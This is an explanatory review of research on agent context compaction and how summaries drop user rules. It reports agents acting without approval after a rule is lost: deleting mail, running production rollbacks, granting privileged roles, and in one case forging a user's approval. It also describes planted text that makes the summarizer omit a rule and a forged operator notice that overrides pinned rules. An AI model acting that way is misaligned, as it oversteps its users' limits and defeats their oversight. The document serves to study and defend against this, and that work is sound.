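Agents broke the rule less often after compaction than when they had no rule because some summaries kept it. For five of the models, Chen had another model judge which summaries still contained the rule. Agents broke it in none of the 90 episodes where it had survived and in 38% of the 315 where it had not. Those counts include episodes with text planted to make the summarizer omit the rule, but three judges checked 81 compaction episodes and found almost the same rates, 0% and 40%. A keyword search across all seven models gave 1% and 43%. Agents that never had the rule violated it 47% of the time, so an agent that loses a rule seems about as likely to break it as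 one that never had it.

Chen argues that compaction can be worse than never stating the rule, because the summary presents the pending task as normal and leaves out the objection to it. The evidence for this is thin, since chance could explain the gaps in both models tested. DeepSeek broke the rule in 16 of 27 episodes (59%) after compaction and in 10 of 27 (37%) when the rule was never stated. Kimi's counts were 16 and 13. The evidence that compaction increases violations is much stronger. In a larger run with five models and 54 episodes per model in each condition, compaction raised the violation rate by 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43).

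The size of the effect depends on the harness. When Chen limited summaries to 300 words, the summaries kept the rule 88% of the time and agents violated it in 7% of episodes. With a 15-word limit, the summaries kept the rule 23% of the time and agents violated it in 28% of episodes. Repeated compaction also raised the violation rate, which reached 78% after four rounds. Compaction caused no additional violations when Chen put the rule in the system message, which the harness did not compact. It raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it was a tool output.

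GLM-5.1's safe result in the table did not hold with other software. When Chen used the summarizer from LangMem, a memory library for agents, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 70% of 20 episodes and DeepSeek in 95%.

### Removing and restoring the rule

Summaries that omit a rule may also be worse in other ways, so the difference between 0% and 38% doesn't prove that the missing rule caused the violations. To test this, Chen changed only whether the summary included the rule. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of episodes when the summary lacked it and in none when Chen put it back, so the rule's absence must have caused the difference.

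GLM also broke no rules with an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, so Chen rules out the length of the text as the cause. But 5,900 tokens is a very short history for an agent. Wang and colleagues found that a model with a history of 100,000 tokens often failed to follow a rule that was still in its original place. Chen's finding that agents never broke a rule they had may therefore not hold in long sessions.

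Another test independently varies which model writes the summary and which model acts on it. Each of three models continued from its own summaries and from those of the other two, with 15 episodes per pairing.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Chen concludes that violations depend on the summarizer, not the agent. Out of 45 episodes with each summarizer, agents broke the rule in 4 with GLM's summaries, 27 with DeepSeek's, and 24 with Claude's. GLM's own good record as an agent evidently came from its summaries, because it broke the rule in more than half of the episodes when it worked from another model's.

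But the agent matters too. With DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule in 14 of 15 episodes and Claude in 5 of 15. The summarizer largely determines whether the rule is missing, and the acting model determines what happens without it. With 15 episodes per pairing, smaller differences, such as those between the three agents that used Claude's summaries, could be noise. The study also has a single author, so it would be good for another team to repeat the experiment with more models.

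### Organizational rules and trained norms

Five of Chen's nine rules are organizational. They forbid actions that would normally be helpful, and a model has no information about them unless someone provides it. The other four forbid actions that models often refuse anyway. The table shows each rule's violation rate after compaction, with 21 episodes per rule.

| Rule | Type | Violations |
|---|---|---|
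| Write email only in English | Organizational | 67% |
| Send no email outside the company | Organizational | 62% |
| Don't send status reports by email | Organizational | 43% |
| Buy nothing above \$100 | Organizational | 43% |
| Deploy only in the approved region | Organizational | 33% |
| Don't delete production data | Safety norm | 14% |
| Don't read secret login keys | Safety norm | 10% |
| Don't disclose social security numbers | Safety norm | 0% |
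| Don't turn off audit logs | Safety norm | 0% |

These rates correspond to 52 violations in 105 episodes for the organizational rules and 5 in 84 for the safety norms, a ratio of 8.3. A model that learned in training to withhold social security numbers will still withhold them when the summary omits the rule, but training doesn't teach it which region a company chose. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that summaries drop organizational rules eight times as often.

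A harness that loses every rule could still get a nearly perfect result on a safety test that asks only for things the model refuses anyway. Yue's instruction to wait for approval was much more like the organizational rules, because deleting unwanted mail is an ordinary job for an email assistant.

### The inbox experiment

Chen's users ask for the forbidden action, whereas Yue says she had told her agent to wait. Wang and colleagues re-created her situation more closely. They gave gpt-oss-120b a mailbox with 460 emails and asked it to go through them and suggest what to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The deletion tool required no further approval, so this instruction was the only safeguard. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and a scripted user told the agent to continue. None of the scripted messages authorized a deletion.

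The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted mail in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. The summary had kept the instruction in 25 of the sessions and lost it in 75. Of the 30 sessions with deletions, 28 were among those that had lost it. This gives

$$P(\text{deletes} \mid \text{dropped}) = \frac{28}{75} \approx 37\%, \qquad P(\text{deletes} \mid \text{kept}) = \frac{2}{25} = 8\%$$

These rates are less precise than 100 sessions would suggest, because the researchers produced only 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, using a different phrase each time, such as "Continue." or "Go on." The 25 sessions that kept the instruction therefore come from about five summaries. The zero deletion rate before compaction comes from only 20 runs. If the true rate were 14%, 20 runs would still show no deletions about 5% of the time.

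A second comparison gives better evidence about the cause. The researchers continued from the same summaries and mailbox state, but repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction. The agent deleted mail in 13 sessions instead of 30. Only the reminder differed, so at least some of the deletions happened because the instruction was missing or hard to notice.

The missing instruction does not easily explain the 13 remaining sessions, because the agent had just received it again. In one of them, the agent wrote a statement that resembled the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while already calling the deletion tool, and eventually deleted eight emails.

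The rest of the summary may explain some of this. In a session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary omitted the instruction and also presented the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, although the user had only asked for suggestions. Repeating "don't act until I tell you to" restores the rule but not the original task, so the agent has to reconcile the rule with the altered task. A test that restores only the rule can therefore underestimate how much harm the summary did.

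### The Missing Boundary

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied agents doing ordinary office and engineering jobs in a simulated environment. An agent might have to prepare a rollback of faulty software to an earlier version, then wait for the release owner's approval. In some runs, a tool for the forbidden step became available partway through the job. There was always a permitted way to finish. They counted a violation only if the forbidden action changed something in the environment, so plans and blocked attempts didn't count.

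The experiment varied whether the context still contained the rules, whether the forbidden action was available, and whether the agent was under pressure, such as a deadline. Five models worked on six kinds of job, for a total of 1,200 runs. The table combines runs with and without pressure, so each row covers 300 runs.

| Rules in context | Forbidden action available | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
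| Yes | No | 0% |
| No | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 9.3% |
| No | Yes | 55.0% |

Ying and colleagues emphasize that a missing rule does little harm unless the agent also has the opportunity to break it. This follows from the design, since an agent can't take an action that isn't available. It is more informative to compare runs where the action was available. In those runs, the violation rate was 9.3% when the rules were present and 55.0% when they were missing. Pressure had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 49.3% to 60.7% when the rules were missing.

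The researchers then tried ten new kinds of job, all of which put pressure on the agent and made the forbidden action available. Agents committed violations in 155 of 250 runs (62%) without the rules in their context, and in none of 250 runs with them. Without the rules, the violation rate ranged from 30% for hy4-preview to 92% for minimax-m2.7, and it varied just as much between jobs. Every agent that handled a production rollback carried it out without approval, but only 20% of those that managed access rights granted a privileged role they shouldn't have.

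To find out whether shortening the history is harmful in itself, Ying and colleagues compared three versions of the context, with 100 runs each:

| Context | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| Full history | 0% |
| Summary with the rules | 0% |
| Summary without the rules | 87% |

The researchers deliberately left the rules out of the summaries in the last row. The 87% therefore estimates how often agents break the rules when a summary omits them, but it does not measure how often a real summarizer would omit them. It is also a high estimate, because the comparison used only the four jobs with the most violations. The 62% from all ten jobs is a better guide. The zero for summaries with the rules is more useful to developers, since it suggests that they can shorten a history without causing violations if they keep the rules.

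In the rollback job, the defective summary kept the goal of restoring the service and the fact that an earlier version was available, but left out the need for approval. This changed the agent's task from preparing the rollback to carrying it out, much as the inbox agent's task changed from suggesting deletions to making them.

### Why some lost rules make no difference

Against these results stands the experiment by Santos-Grueiro, in which no model proposed a forbidden action, even in the 20 of 90 trials where the harness had removed or damaged the rule. Luck is an unlikely explanation. If agents without the rule broke it 37% of the time, as in the inbox experiment, the chance of seeing no violation in 20 independent trials would be

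$$(1 - 0.37)^{20} \approx 0.0001$$

Of the 90 responses, 21 were malformed and 9 were unnecessary refusals, so those trials could not have shown much. But the agents completed the task safely in the other 60, so the difference more likely comes from what they had to do at the decisive step.

| Experiment | Situation at the decisive step | Violations with rule | Violations without rule |
|---|---|---|---|
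| Chen, five models | The user asks for the forbidden action | 0 of 90 | 38% of 315 |
| Wang and colleagues, inbox | The user says to continue, and the summary may describe the task as deletion | 2 of 25 | 28 of 75 |
| Ying and colleagues, ten jobs | The forbidden action is a quick way to finish the job | 0 of 250 | 155 of 250 |
| Santos-Grueiro | The request is neutral, and the tool descriptions hint at the rule | 0 of 70 | 0 of 20 |

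Santos-Grueiro's agents had little reason to break the rule, because the final request was something like "resolve the ticket". In separate tests, he removed rules by hand, and the effect depended on the task. Models disclosed documents they should have protected, but in a cloud administration task they asked for approval or refused, even though they had a tool for disabling access controls. This matches Chen's finding that a missing rule does the most damage when it forbids something the model would otherwise do.

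Santos-Grueiro concludes only that the absence of a rule doesn't establish unsafe behaviour, not that losing rules is harmless. To judge how much a rule matters, researchers need to know how the same agent behaves in the same situation when it has never had the rule. Chen's experiment includes this condition, but the inbox experiment does not.

Compacting an agent's history earlier seems to have little effect on some models' task scores. Salle and colleagues varied the length at which the harness compacts the history from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens, barely changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a window of 400,000 tokens, did worse with early compaction on PaperBench, where agents replicate research papers. It scored about 0.60 with limits of 260,000 tokens or more but only 0.38 with a limit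 of 160,000. Its score stayed about the same on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild existing software. The tests used three papers and two programs, with two runs per setting, so they could have missed moderate effects.

Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because the goal never changes and the agent's work stays on disk, so the agent can reread its files and recover most of what the summary left out. This would explain why GPT-5.3-Codex held up on ProgramBench, where nearly everything it needs is in the files. The researchers could not determine why GPT-5.3-Codex did worse than the other models on PaperBench. It may write poorer summaries, or the newer models may have been trained more to continue after a compaction.

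On ProgramBench, GPT-5.4's scores held steady even though its summaries had lost most of the rules against cheating. This can happen because the scores measure the finished work, not how the agent produced it. Whether losing a fact changes what an agent does depends on what the agent would do without the fact and whether it can recover it. An agent can often work out a forgotten feature requirement from the code, but a forgotten order to wait for approval may not be recorded anywhere else.

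### How much an agent needs from its past

Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Dude, Where's My State?*, define exactly how much information from its history an agent needs. They divide a run after step $t$ into the history and the work that remains. Two histories are equivalent if the agent should produce the same outputs after either one, whatever happens next. Suppose that all possible histories fall into $N_t$ groups of equivalent histories. The Execution Information Requirement is then

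$$\text{EIR}_t = \log_2 N_t \text{ bits}$$

The agent must know which group its history belongs to, but it can forget everything else. In the researchers' example, an agent has been looking for a bug in how a program handles time zones. It now has to name the file to edit and say whether the program should return times with or without a time zone. The six possible histories lead to only four different pairs of answers, so the agent needs to remember $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, no matter how many files it opened.

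The agent needs to remember even less about the rule for release artifacts. Suppose its only remaining task is to delete everything it is allowed to delete. It must know whether that includes the artifacts. They are protected if the user gave the rule and verification Z has not succeeded, and unprotected in every other case. The agent needs 1 bit to distinguish these two groups of cases.

If a new build may arrive later with its own result for Z, the agent needs slightly more. A history without the rule now differs from one in which the rule exists and Z has succeeded, because the rule will apply again to the new build. There are three groups:

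- no rule
- a rule, with Z successful on the current build
- a rule, with Z not yet successful on the current build

The requirement rises to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits. An agent can fail badly over a fact that takes up almost no space.

This also refines the argument that no summary can be safe for every question. Every summary makes some different histories look the same, but this causes errors only when the remaining work requires different actions for those histories.

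Mehrotra and colleagues divide the requirement by the available storage, also in bits, and call the result information pressure. If it exceeds 1, no agent can be right in every case. If it is 1 or less, success is possible, but the agent may still store the wrong things. Santos-Grueiro's normalized pressure instead compares the length of the whole history with the available space, including any history the agent doesn't need. A session can therefore have high normalized pressure but almost no information pressure if the agent needs very little of its history.

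Calculating the requirement under this definition means specifying every possible history, every possible continuation and the correct output for each, which is feasible for an artificial task but rarely for a real one. The requirement also covers the worst case, so it doesn't predict how often an agent will fail.

### Testing missing facts with LACUNA

Mehrotra and colleagues built LACUNA, a framework that generates tasks in which each step depends on known results from earlier steps. The researchers can withhold one result and observe what the model does at the step that needs it. They check that the model can do the task with all the information before they blame an error on missing information.

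In one task, the agent alternated between storing values and recalling them. A request could require a result from up to eight steps earlier, but the harness supplied only the four latest results. When the result the agent needed was no longer in context, the researchers ran the step in three versions. The table gives the average accuracy of four models.

| Added to the context | Correct answers |
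|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.3% |
| An irrelevant value of the same length | 0% |
| The missing result | 100% |

Chen's test also restored the missing information, but it didn't use an irrelevant value as a control. Mehrotra and colleagues did, so they can rule out the possibility that adding text would have helped regardless of its content. The irrelevant value even did harm, perhaps because the models mistook it for the answer. If so, a fact attached to the wrong object could be worse than a missing one.

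The effect was smaller in a task where the agent had to report the largest of several values. Accuracy was again 100% with the missing result restored, but already 64.2% with nothing added and 71.4% with an irrelevant value added. As with the rules, losing a fact does harm only when it would have changed the outcome, and here the missing value was often not the largest.

Some errors appeared long after the loss that caused them. In one run of 64 additions, the agent gave 19 wrong answers because an input was missing. It gave another 26 because it correctly added earlier results that were already wrong. Someone who examined only one of those 26 steps would find every input present and the arithmetic correct. To find the cause, they would have to trace the inputs back to the step where the first one went missing.

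Enough storage did not guarantee success either. In the addition task, the agent needed the latest 16 results and had room for all of them. Accuracy was 41.0% when the harness discarded whatever the agent had gone longest without using, and 93.4% when it kept the latest 16 results. Restoring the discarded results brought accuracy back to 93.4%, while adding irrelevant values instead raised it only to 44.4%.

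LACUNA can also let agents rebuild a missing result from earlier ones. Mehrotra and colleagues call the results and calculations needed for this the missing result's recovery cone. The cone can be large because the earlier results may be missing too. In 88 attempts, agents recovered the result 69 times and never read more than they had to. In the other 19, they stopped too early. An agent may therefore fail to recover a fact even when it can access everything it needs, so Salle and colleagues' explanation for stable task scores needs a qualification.

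These tasks involve numbers rather than prohibitions. An agent that has lost a number usually gives a wrong answer, which a test can catch. A lost prohibition can be harder to notice, because the agent can still finish its task perfectly and the result may not look wrong.

Logs of real work are harder to interpret than such experiments. Mehrotra and colleagues estimated how much earlier information agents needed in 3,592 runs of the coding agent OpenHands. Runs that needed more of it failed more often, but harder tasks also tend to need more of it. After the researchers accounted for task difficulty and run length, each doubling of the amount needed was associated with only 1.6% higher odds of failure, which was not statistically significant ($p = 0.19$). A failure late in a demanding run is therefore weak evidence that the agent had lost something. Restoring the fact at the step in question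 and rerunning that step gives stronger evidence.

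## Keeping key facts in the context

In the experiments by Chen and by Ying and colleagues, agents rarely broke a rule that was still in their context, so the obvious remedy is to keep the rules there. A harness can exempt rules from summarizing, stop if they don't fit, or use a program to enforce them when the agent calls a tool. Other methods try to improve the summary as a whole, but a summary that lets the agent continue its task may still omit rules.

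### Pinning and the system message

The simplest method, which Chen calls constraint pinning, requires no extra model training. The harness copies each rule into a separate store that the summarizer doesn't rewrite. After every compaction, it adds the stored rules to the new context word for word. It also checks at each step that the context still implies them.

The seven models Chen tested broke a rule in 30% of episodes after ordinary compaction, but in none of the 189 episodes with pinning. Pinning still prevented violations when Chen planted text in the agent's data to make the summarizer omit the rule, because it doesn't depend on what the summary contains. The pinned text took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

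A safeguard can also make an agent refuse things it is allowed to do. To test for this, Chen gave three models seven kinds of permitted request, such as an email to a colleague or a purchase below the spending limit. The models completed 99% of these requests with pinning and 90% when the rule was in its original place in the full history, so pinning did not make them overcautious.

Chen then compared pinning with two other safeguards, using the five organizational rules and three models. The first safeguard puts the rule in the system message, which the harness doesn't summarize. The second labels outside content as untrusted, a common defence against planted instructions.

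| Safeguard | Violations after ordinary compaction | Violations with planted text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 42% |
| Label on untrusted content | 43% | 45% |
| Rule in the system message | 0% | 0% |
| Pinning | 0% | 0% |

The label can't restore a rule that is already missing from the summary. Putting a rule in the system message works as well as pinning it and is simpler, but usually only the agent's operator can write to the system message. Pinning gives the same protection to rules that a user types in the chat or that the agent reads in a memory file.

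Pinning only works for rules that the harness can quote. If a user rejects three drafts as too informal, their preference is clear, but they haven't stated a rule to copy. Pinning also doesn't correct errors in the rest of the summary. In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, repeating the instruction did not prevent every deletion, possibly because some summaries had changed the task. Removing invented entries requires a separate filter, such as the one by Min and Chen.

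A forged message can also cause the model to break a pinned rule. Chen added a notice to the recent conversation that claimed to come from the operator and to replace the pinned rules. Violations rose from 0% to 17%. When he marked the rules as pinned by the operator and impossible to override from the conversation, the rate was 10%. With 60 episodes per condition, the drop from 17% to 10% is about four episodes, so the marking may not have helped. Chen argues that a model can't reliably distinguish a real update from a forged one if both reach it as text in the same context. The operator would need a separate channel for changing rules.

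Chen's tests also don't show whether a model still follows a pinned rule long after a compaction, because the forbidden request comes right after it, when the rule is still close by. In a real session, the agent might add another 100,000 tokens before the harness compacts again. Pinning the rule once per compaction would keep it in the context, but the model might not follow it once it is that far back, as CONPACT's tests with full histories showed. Repeating the rule at every step would probably help, but would add those 47 tokens each time.

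### A separate list of standing instructions

A harness can pin a rule only after something has recognized it as a rule. Wang and colleagues use a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to recognize standing instructions and keep a list of them while the session is running.

Each time the user writes, the small model receives the new message, the agent's previous message and the list so far. It uses the agent's message to interpret requests such as "do that going forward", and the list only to avoid duplicates. The model adds an instruction only if it would clearly still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. Each entry is a one-sentence version of the instruction, with a short quotation as evidence.

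At compaction, the harness appends the list $S_t$ to the ordinary summary:

$$\hat{H}_t = C(H_t) \oplus S_t$$

The summarizer $C$ stays the same. The table shows the results for CONPACT's three controlled scenarios, averaged over the shortening methods.

| Scenario | Instructions kept by the summary | Instructions on the list | Compliance, summary only | Compliance, summary and list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
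| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

With the list, compliance was within 2.2 percentage points of the rate for models that received the original instruction right before the question. The list is also quick to maintain because the small model reads very little of the history. Maintaining it took 0.03 seconds for a 100,000-token research run with one user message, and at most 13 seconds for a chat history with hundreds of user messages.

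The list was least reliable for instructions about what the agent may do, such as "never send an email", which can do the most damage if lost. It contained 88.2% of these instructions on average and only 82.7% in the chat histories, compared with 97.1% of preferences.

The test also favoured this method. In CONPACT's standard setting, each planted instruction begins with "For the rest of this session", so the small model can easily tell that the instruction belongs on the list. The results don't cover the 126 constraints from GitHub issues, whose writers had no reason to use such a phrase. Retention also doesn't measure how many entries were on the list by mistake. Because the small model looks for instructions only in the user's messages, it can't list a rule that the agent read in a file or an email.

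The procedure, as described, adds instructions to the list but never removes them. Suppose a user says "don't act until I tell you to" and gives permission an hour later. After the next compaction, the list still contains the instruction, but the summary may omit the permission. The agent would then have to ask again, which is a nuisance but better than acting without permission.

### Typed compaction

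Zerhoudi and colleagues go further and sort the whole text by how much each item can safely be reworded. Their compaction method, TypeCompact, uses five types and is part of the same system as their typed search. The shares come from 2,000 items in agent configuration files that annotators labelled.

| Type | Example | Treatment | Share of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Never prescribe contraindicated drugs | Word for word | 12.3% |
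| Procedure | Run the tests before merging | Word for word | 28.7% |
| Belief | The server uses HTTPS | Shortened | 31.4% |
| Preference | Indent with two spaces | Shortened | 14.2% |
| Past event | Reworked the login module yesterday | Placeholder | 13.4% |

TypeCompact has to fit these items into a budget of $B$ tokens:

1. A classifier estimates the probability that an item is a constraint. The harness multiplies this by a weight for the item's source, such as 1.5 for the system message, 1.0 for the user and 0.6 for a retrieved document.
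2. If the result reaches a threshold, or the classifier can't decide, the item joins the protected set $H$. The harness also records the item's key words for a later check.
3. Items that are probably procedures join $H$ too.
4. The harness removes duplicates and measures $H$. If $\ell(H) > B$, it stops and returns "Unsafe".
5. Otherwise, it uses the remaining $B - \ell(H)$ tokens for the shortened items and placeholders.
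6. A program searches the finished text for the key words of every constraint. If any are missing, it restores the original sentence. If there is no room for it, the program returns "Unsafe".

If the budget is 1,000 tokens and the rules and procedures take up 700, 300 tokens remain for everything else. If they take up 1,100, TypeCompact produces no text, because it would have to drop something that must be kept. The harness then has to find more room or split the material into parts.

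The source weights make it harder for planted text to take up protected space, but they can also keep real rules out. If the threshold were 0.5, a rule in a retrieved document would need a classifier confidence of 83% to be protected, compared with 50% for the same rule from the user.

When files were cut to half their original length, TypeCompact preserved all constraints, while the best ordinary summarizer preserved 53%. At a quarter of the length, the figures were 95% and 39%, and at a tenth, 80% and 24%. The 100% result is largely a product of the method, because TypeCompact copies the items that the classifier labels as constraints, and the score counts those same items. The losses at a tenth of the length presumably come from files whose protected items didn't fit. Protecting constraints also leaves less room for other items. At half the length, TypeCompact preserved about half of the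 beliefs and preferences, while keeping only the beginning of the file preserved 75% of beliefs and 63% of preferences.

The refusals matter most for files that consist largely of rules and procedures. When these made up more than 40% of the text, TypeCompact returned "Unsafe" in 28% of cases and preserved every constraint in the rest. Without the final check, it appeared to preserve all constraints in these files but dropped an average of 57% of them.

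Zerhoudi and colleagues also tested what agents did with the compacted text. In 200 medical scenarios, an agent had to decide whether to give a treatment or refuse, based on official drug warnings. It decided correctly in 97.0% of cases with TypeCompact, 92.5% with a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 98.0% when the harness had cut off the end of the text. The test therefore shows an advantage over summarizing but not over truncation. TypeCompact had lost nine of the warnings because the classifier hadn't recognized them as constraints.

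TypeCompact did beat truncation in two sets of customer-service tasks, which measure whether an agent completes the task under a company's policy. In the retail tasks, agents succeeded in 37.7% of runs with TypeCompact and 29.2% with truncation, but TypeCompact's text was 70% longer. In the airline tasks, they succeeded in 26.5% of runs with TypeCompact and 15.4% with truncation. The airline result is better evidence that the choice of items matters, because TypeCompact's text was slightly shorter there. Agents with the full airline policy still did better than either, succeeding in 34.2% of runs.

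### Checking that all the rules fit

TypeCompact checks for room when it shortens the text. Santos-Grueiro proposes a check before every model call, because the rules that apply can change between compactions. At that point, the harness doesn't know which action the model will choose. It therefore collects every rule that could apply to any action available for the request:

$$A^+ = \bigcup_{\alpha \in \mathcal{C}} \text{ApplicablePolicies}(P, X, \alpha)$$

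Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of possible actions, $P$ is the store of rules, and $X$ is trusted information about the situation, such as which repository the agent is working in. If the agent has tools for deleting files and sending email, the harness includes the rules for both, even if the model turns out to need neither.

The harness then checks whether all these rules fit in the space it has reserved for them. If they don't, it doesn't call the model. It can instead split the task, request more space, ask a person or block all actions with outside effects.

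Santos-Grueiro tried this on 48 constructed cases, many of which had more rules than would fit.

| Method | Model called with a rule missing | Harness refused to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the applicable rules | 25 | 0 |
| Copy the applicable rules, with extra space | 20 | 0 |
| Copy the applicable rules, with the check | 0 | 25 |
| Copy every rule, with the check | 0 | 48 |

The check turns 25 unnoticed omissions into 25 refusals that somebody has to deal with, but it doesn't make any more rules fit. Copying every rule, whether or not it applies, is worse because it also stops the agent in the 23 cases where the applicable rules would have fitted. The cases were built to cause overload, so they don't show how often a real agent would have to stop.

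Santos-Grueiro also describes a fuller design, ControlCapsule, which records where each rule came from and exactly what it refers to. These records take up space, so the harness refused in 27 cases with a compact version and in 31 with a longer one. He concedes that the design has no measured advantage over copying the applicable rules word for word and checking that they fit. These results cover only the text that reaches the model, not what the model does with it.

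### Enforcement at the tool

Even with every rule in its context, the model still decides whether to follow them. A program between the model and its tools can check each tool call against the rules before the call takes effect, even if the rules are missing from the model's context. Santos-Grueiro suggests storing each rule as a record of who it applies to, which action and object it covers, whether it allows or forbids the action, what condition applies, and what evidence would satisfy that condition.

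Under the stored rule about release artifacts, the repository agent could not delete them until the test system reports that Z succeeded on the current build. If the model proposed a deletion, the program would look up the result and block the call if Z had not succeeded, even if a summary had dropped the rule or wrongly stated that Z had passed. Chen's forged notice would not affect this check either, because it changes only the model's context, not the stored record.

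If the deletion tool in the inbox experiment had required an approval that only the user could give, it would have blocked every unauthorized deletion, including those after the reminder.

This method works only for rules that a program can evaluate. A program can easily compare a purchase with a \$100 limit, but it can't decide whether a question is too trivial to send to a client. A rule that a user types in the chat must also be recognized as a rule and saved as a record before the program can enforce it. And if the model has lost the rule, it may keep making plans that depend on an action the program will block. Santos-Grueiro therefore recommends enforcement in addition to keeping the rules in the context. His main test with models can't show how much enforcement adds, because the models proposed nothing that needed blocking.

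### Compacting sooner

A harness could compact more often, because summaries of shorter histories keep more instructions. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic recommends compacting at only 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work.

It is doubtful whether this protects rules over a whole session. A harness that compacts after every 10,000 tokens would do so ten times in 100,000 tokens. With the roughly 90% retention that CONPACT found for tool-use histories of that length, a rule's chance of surviving all ten would be

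$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

This is almost the same as the 36% the best open-weight summarizer achieved when it compacted 100,000 tokens at once. The calculation is rough, because a rule already in a summary may be easier or harder to keep than one in a user's message. Wang and colleagues measured only single compactions and note that they did not test this trade-off.

### Testing a summary against the agent's next steps

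A summarizer has to predict what the agent will need later. Slipstream, the system by Chen and colleagues, reduces this uncertainty by letting the agent continue for a few steps before switching to the summary.

When the history reaches the limit, a model starts to write the summary in the background while the agent keeps working with the full history. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken another 2.1 steps on average in web searches and 3.7 in software tasks. A judge model checks whether the summary contains the facts and constraints that the agent relied on in these steps, and whether it supports the same plan. If the judge gives the summary at least 7 out of 10, the harness replaces the old history with it and adds the new steps. Otherwise, the judge describes the problem, and the harness corrects the summary before using it.

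With ordinary compaction, the agent's next steps are based on the summary, so they can look consistent with it even if the summary is wrong. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another. The instruction in the summary was to remove them everywhere, and the agent did. An agent with the full history would have planned to leave the second file alone, and the judge could have noticed that this plan contradicted the summary.

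Chen and colleagues tested Slipstream with two open-weight models on web searches and software issues, with three compaction limits for each. It raised the success rate in all 12 settings, by between 1.3 and 8.8 percentage points, and shortened the runs by 11% to 40%. Compacting in the background without the judge saved time but did not improve success, so the gain came from checking and correcting the summaries. But the limits in the software tasks were only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, so the gain may differ for agents that compact far less often.

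The tests measured task success and speed, not whether the summaries kept a user's rules. The judge can catch a missing rule only if the rule matters in the few steps that the agent takes while the summary is being written. An agent that is still fixing a bug, perhaps a hundred steps before the cleanup, has no reason to mention release artifacts, so a summary without the rule about them would pass.

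## Checking that the fact was in front of the model

Safeguards can fail, and many agents run without them. When an agent breaks a rule, an investigator first has to check whether the rule was in the decision state, the exact text the model received for that step. The full transcript isn't enough to tell, because it still includes text that the harness had removed from the model's context by then.

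### Why the transcript is not enough

One of Anthropic's features clears old tool outputs from a request on the company's servers, before the request reaches the model. The developer's program keeps the "full, unmodified conversation history", according to Anthropic's *Context editing*. Suppose the agent read the rule about verification Z in a release guide, and the servers later cleared that output. The developer's copy would still contain the whole guide, but the model would no longer have it.

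A transcript can also omit text the model received, such as tool descriptions or notes from memory. In all 90 of Santos-Grueiro's trials, the tool descriptions contained hints of the rule, which a search of the conversation alone would have missed. Tool descriptions can change, too. In ATBench, a public collection of agent runs, he found modified tool descriptions in 113 of 1,000 records, and in 65 of those records the agent used a modified tool.

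A saved request may omit part of what the model received, even though OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each request for text as "independent and stateless". Developers can send OpenAI only the newest user message and the ID of the previous response, and the server supplies the rest. A log of such requests would contain "finish the cleanup" and an ID, but not the rule.

The provider may also add its own text. OpenAI's API rejected requests of about 300,000 tokens as too long for GPT-5.4-mini, which has an advertised window of 400,000. Wang and colleagues suspected a hidden system prompt, although space reserved for the answer could also explain the rejections.

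Public data seldom include full records of how the harness assembled the model's input. Santos-Grueiro examined four collections totaling more than 50,000 agent runs and test cases. Agents in these collections often work with rules and untrusted text side by side, but the collections lack those records, so he couldn't estimate how often rules go missing.

### What the harness should record

To make decision states recoverable, a harness needs to save:

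- the exact request for each model call, with system instructions, tool descriptions and settings
- every summary, with the prompt behind it and the part of the history it replaced
- what the harness or the provider removed, and at which step
- what each memory search returned at the time, since the stored notes may change later
- which version of each rule was in force

The last item matters because rules change. Wang and colleagues treat a standing instruction as valid until the user revises or revokes it or its scope ends. If the user lifted the ban on deletions at step 150, a deletion at step 210 does not violate the instruction. If the rule was in a file, an investigator who opens that file a week later may find a different version.

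Santos-Grueiro proposes that the harness write a manifest for every call, listing the rules that applied and the rules that reached the model. Each rule would have a hash, a short code that changes whenever the rule's text does. The manifest would also record whether each rule still referred to the right object, how many tokens the rules and the other text took up, and whether the harness had refused to continue. An investigator could then find a missing rule by comparing the two lists. But a rule that the harness never recognized as one would appear on neither list, so a manifest can't replace the text itself.

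Saving every request takes fairly little space. An agent that makes 210 calls averaging 100,000 tokens sends 21 million tokens, or roughly 84 megabytes of text. Most of that is repetition, so the harness could store each message once and list which messages each request contained. Privacy is a bigger obstacle, because the requests may contain private mail or passwords. Santos-Grueiro's released data omit the raw text of the histories he replayed but include token counts and similar details. Others can use these to check whether an early message would have fitted in the context window, but not whether a summary weakened it.

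In Salle and colleagues' setup, the harness saves a history file before each compaction. The file contains much of this record, including the system prompt and all tool outputs. They intended it for the agent, but an investigator could use it too. Right after a compaction, the context consists of the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. An investigator who has these, along with the tool descriptions and the messages that followed, can rebuild the context the model had at each later decision.

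### The audit in order

With these records, an investigator can proceed as follows:

1. Locate the consequential action. This is the tool call that had the effect, not the agent's later account of it. If the agent wrote a deletion script at step 190 and ran it at step 210, both steps need checking.
2. Recover the decision state for that call.
3. Search all of it for the fact, including tool descriptions and memory results. The search shouldn't end at the first match, because a summary can contain an altered version of an instruction that is still intact elsewhere in the context.
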